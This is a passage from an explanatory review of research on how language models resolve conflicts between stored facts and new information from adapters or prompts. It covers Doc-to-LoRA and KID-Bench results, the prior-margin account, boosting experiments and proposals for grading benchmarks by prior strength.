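The new answer o* beats the original answer o if the intervention margin is larger than the prior margin. Cheng and colleagues expect the prior margin to grow with the logarithm of how often the fact appeared in training.

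Suppose a model gives the true answer about an obscure town a probability of 0.50 and the false one 0.05. The true answer is ten times as probable, so the prior margin is ln 10, or 2.3. Suppose also that a fact about a famous city appears 100 times as often. If the margin grows by exactly the natural logarithm of the frequency, the city's margin is 4.6 larger, or 6.9, which makes the true answer 1,000 times as probable as the false one.

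| | Obscure town | Famous city |
|---|---|---|
| Prior margin | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Intervention margin of 4 | New answer 5.5 times as probable | Original answer 18 times as probable |
| Intervention margin of 8 | New answer 298 times as probable | New answer 3 times as probable |

The same intervention overrides the fact about the town but not the one about the city. Doubling its strength overrides both, but the larger change to the weights may also affect the model's other answers.

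### Adapters written from a document

Cheng and colleagues tested this account on Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter. A frozen language model first processes the document. The hypernetwork then uses the resulting hidden states to produce the adapter's two thin matrices, A and B, for the second MLP matrix in each layer of the model that will answer the questions.

The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that let a model answer questions about a document that was no longer in its context. Its training didn't distinguish new information from information that contradicted what the model had already learned, so Cheng and colleagues expected its adapters to be about as strong for famous facts as for obscure ones.

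They wrote KID-Bench, a set of 489 questions, to test this. The last column gives the accuracy of Doc-to-LoRA with Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters:

| Kind of question | Number | Example of a document | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 245 | ZephyrTech, an invented company, was founded in 2021 | 96.7% |
| Combination | 50 | NordFjord is a Finnish company | 68.0% |
| Light conflict | 64 | The 2028 Olympics are in Berlin | 57.8% |
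| Medium conflict | 61 | The speed of light is 250,000 km/s | 55.7% |
| Deep conflict | 69 | The capital of France has moved to Lyon | 46.4% |

The combination questions are meant to require both the document and the model's existing knowledge. But the example question for NordFjord is about which currency Finland uses, and a model can answer that without the document.

Cheng and colleagues assigned the three conflict levels by judgement, and the 11-point difference between light and deep conflicts is small for groups of this size. They then measured prior strength directly, as the average log-probability the unmodified model gave to the tokens of the true answer. When they sorted the 194 conflict questions by this measure, accuracy fell from 68% in the quarter with the weakest priors to 16% in the quarter with the strongest.

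The results for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, look more like a sudden drop. Accuracy was between 55% and 59% in the three groups with weaker priors and 19% in the strongest group, which had only 16 questions. We would expect such a drop if every adapter supplied the same margin, but we would also expect the adapters to override nearly all the weaker priors. They failed to override more than 40% of them, so something other than prior strength must also cause failures.

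### Boosting the adapter

If an adapter contains the right information but is too weak, multiplying it by a constant should help. Cheng and colleagues multiplied A by 1.75 in the quarter of layers with the largest adapter matrices. In a second version, they first asked the unmodified model the question. Unless the model expressed uncertainty, they doubled A in the third of layers with the largest matrices.

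| Gemma's accuracy | Plain adapter | Selected layers boosted | Stronger boost if the model seems sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | 96.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Combinations | 68.0% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Light conflicts | 57.8% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| Medium conflicts | 55.7% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Deep conflicts | 46.4% | 60.9% | 71.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 28.0% | 23.3% | 20.2% |

The last row shows the main drawback, which is a form of bleedover. The adapter lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions unrelated to the documents. The model scored 31.5% without an adapter, and Cheng and colleagues restored the score to 31.2% by switching the adapter off whenever the question shared no important words with the document.

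The second version's advantage probably comes mostly from its stronger boost, because the uncertainty check flagged almost every question as a possible conflict. Doubling A in the top quarter of the layers gave 68.1% on deep conflicts without the check, close to the 71.0% with it.

Larger boosts do more damage, especially when they aren't limited to selected layers. With a multiplier of 3, boosting only the selected layers lowered the model's score on a reading test from 70.0 to 64.2, while boosting all layers lowered it to 47.5.

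### Too weak, or the wrong change?

Boosting adds no new information about the document, so its success is good evidence that many adapters had the right content but were too weak. Accuracy also depended on which layers were boosted. On 30 deep conflicts, it was 43% when boosting the layers with the largest adapter matrices, 31% with random layers, and 23% with the layers that had the smallest matrices, the same as with no boost.

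Cheng and colleagues consider their strongest evidence to be that the inequality correctly predicted the winner for all 194 questions. But this result was guaranteed. They calculated the intervention margin by subtracting the logits without the adapter from those with it, so

intervention margin − prior margin = logit of o* with adapter − logit of o with adapter

The left side is positive exactly when the new answer has the higher final logit, so the inequality would match the outcome even if the adapter contained nonsense.

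The same measurements show that the adapters varied widely in strength. The standard deviation of their margins was 1.61 times the mean. If the margins followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the adapters would have favoured the original answer, and boosting those would strengthen that preference. With a multiplier of 3, Gemma still failed on 23% of deep conflicts. Boosting removed a little over half of the original failures, so a lack of strength explains many of them but probably not all.

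In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how an adapter changes the hidden state, using another hypernetwork, SHINE, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. They split the change just before the answer into a part along the original hidden state and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles made the adapter's answer much more probable, while the other part had little effect. This is partly to be expected, because the model rescales the hidden state before converting it into probabilities, which cancels most changes in its length.

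In a more informative experiment, they averaged the right-angle changes over 1,000 questions and added multiples of this average to the hidden states for 100 new questions. Larger multiples moved more probability to the adapter's answers. An average over so many facts can't contain the answer to a new question, so adding it presumably changes how much the model relies on the adapter. The strength of an adapter's influence therefore seems partly separate from the fact it contains.

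Strengthening a new answer doesn't necessarily remove the old one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on an updated fact can produce the new answer but still accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to check them.

### The same contest in the prompt

Prior strength also matters when the new fact is in the prompt. In 2024, Wu, Wu and Zou published *ClashEval*, a set of over 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and they distorted that answer by different amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

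When GPT-4o knew the right answer and the passage was wrong, it followed the passage 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. Models followed the passage less often when they had been more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in that answer's probability, the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also rejected large distortions more often than small ones.

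The margin account fits both results. Confidence raises the original answer's logit, and an absurd answer starts with a low logit. But an absurd answer may also make the model rely less on the whole passage, and *ClashEval* doesn't separate these explanations.

Newer models, too, are more easily misled by plausible errors than by obvious ones. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model usually answered correctly, then had a language model write a document supporting the most plausible wrong answer. The models usually chose that answer. They followed the document least often in another dataset, FaithEval, whose claims openly contradict common sense. Only about a third of the models' responses mentioned any conflict.

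*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tests prior strength more directly, with 450 questions grouped by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. One false sentence before the question was enough to change nearly every answer from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even for famous subjects. In a second test, the model first answered the question itself and then received the false sentence. This is how often it switched to the false answer:

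| Model | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

When a model states its own answer first, that answer becomes part of the conversation, which gives it extra support. GPT-5.5 got only 62% of the 450 questions right without a document, so some of its answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses.

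Instructions had an even larger effect than fame. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document, but 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma, which gave the new answer to 63.8% of the medium and deep conflicts when the document was in the prompt, and to 99.2% when it was also told to trust the document. A prompt that makes clear which source to use can therefore completely override even a firmly held fact.

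Zheng and colleagues took 3,268 facts that Qwen3 knew, drawn from CounterFact and a second dataset, and for each fact put one false answer in the prompt and a different one in the adapter. The model followed the prompt 57% of the time, the adapter 27% and its prior knowledge 9%. Where it kept its original answer, it had given that answer an average probability of 0.96, compared with 0.84 where it followed the prompt. Swapping the two false answers left the overall shares almost unchanged, so the prompt's advantage didn't come from having more believable answers.

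### Is it really frequency?

Confidence and page views are only proxies for how often a fact appeared in training. Cheng and colleagues couldn't measure that frequency for Gemma or Mistral because the training data isn't public. Instead, they checked how common the words in the true answers were, and found that adapters overrode answers with common words slightly more often (64%) than answers with rarer ones (53%). But a common word can belong to a rare fact, so this result is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

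*LMEnt* (2025) provides a better test because it includes models with known training data. A model counted as edited if it answered "Rome" after the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Facts were harder to override if the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in the model's training data.

However, false answers that had often appeared with the subject were also harder to introduce. The simplest version of the margin account suggests the opposite, since frequent mentions of France and Rome together should make "Rome" a more likely answer to begin with. Perhaps such text also teaches the model how the two are related, which makes it clearer that Rome isn't the French capital.

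Frequency may matter less in models trained on more text. *Memory vs. Context?* repeated a 2023 experiment on world capitals with 31 models. In 17 of them, the capitals of frequently mentioned countries were harder to override, but the effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. These models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, so they may have learned even the rarer capitals very well. The paper estimated frequency from general word counts, though, which may not match Qwen's training data.

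How changeable a fact is also seems to matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts which change over time or are disputed were harder to override through the prompt than stable ones, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect, but most of its questions were about films and books, whose facts rarely change.

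For edits to the weights, how common the new answer is may also matter. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) looked at individual edits that later training had undone and found that they tended to involve rare terms. The model often gave a more common word of the same kind instead of returning to its original answer. These are selected examples, so they only suggest a pattern.

### Attention heads that carry both answers

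Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same attention head can promote both the answer a model remembers and the answer in its prompt. Some earlier research had divided these roles between memory heads and context heads. The margin account is easiest to picture with a similar division, as two separate stores of remembered and newly given information, but the model may not separate them so cleanly.

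They gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model false capitals, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph, and switched off its attention heads one at a time. With the single sentence, the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital should be memory heads. With the paragraph, however, removing two of these four lowered that probability. For one head, removal raised it by 13 percentage points with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph.

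The effects of switching off several heads weren't additive. With the misleading paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off ten gave only 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that each head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so switching off one head can change what the others do.

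The inequality still holds because it only compares final logits, but its two sides aren't independent, since a passage can weaken the model's recall of the original fact as well as support a new answer. A prior margin measured without the passage may therefore not predict the model's answer when the passage is present. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study in which even an irrelevant passage made models abandon their trained answer more than 60% of the time.

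Overriding a stored fact also involves layers across much of the network. When Cheng and colleagues removed the boosted adapter from one third of Gemma's layers at a time, accuracy on deep conflicts fell from 71.0% to 52.2% for the early layers, 40.6% for the middle layers and 17.4% for the late layers. In Mistral, the middle layers mattered most. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied contradictions within a model's own training data and found that the most influential attention heads were mostly in the last layers.

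### Grading scores by prior strength

Gemma's average of 53% on KID-Bench's conflict questions doesn't show the fall from 68% to 16%. Averages can also rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose a benchmark has 80 weakly held facts and 20 firmly held ones. Method A overrides 95% of the weakly held facts and 10% of the firmly held ones, for an average of 78%. Method B overrides 75% of each, so its average is lower, even though it overrides 15 of the firmly held facts and method A overrides only two.

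The plain Doc-to-LoRA adapter scored 92.8% on 500 CounterFact questions, but only 42.5% on 40 questions in the same style about famous facts, such as who founded a technology company. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high CounterFact score to the model's weak priors about the facts in that benchmark. The two sets may differ in other ways, but a near-maximum CounterFact score is weak evidence of how the method handles famous facts.

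Benchmarks should therefore group facts by the prior margin of the model under test and report a score for each group. This requires measuring the original and new answers before the intervention, in several wordings, because wording can have a large effect. In *Memory vs. Context?*, changing the question to an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" shifted one model's use of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

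The groups should use margins rather than probabilities, because probabilities bunch together near 1. Original answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost equally secure, but their margins are 4.6 and 9.2 if the false answer has all the remaining probability. KID-Bench's three levels show that human judgements of how well known a fact is can't replace margins. COUNTER makes a good start by checking whether a model gives the original answer beforehand, but it doesn't measure how firmly the model holds that answer.

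Answers about firmly held facts need especially careful scoring. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a language model used as a judge may be biased by its own knowledge. If the judge has also learned that Paris is the capital of France, it might mark "Lyon" wrong even when that is the expected answer. Comparing these answers directly with the expected ones is safer.
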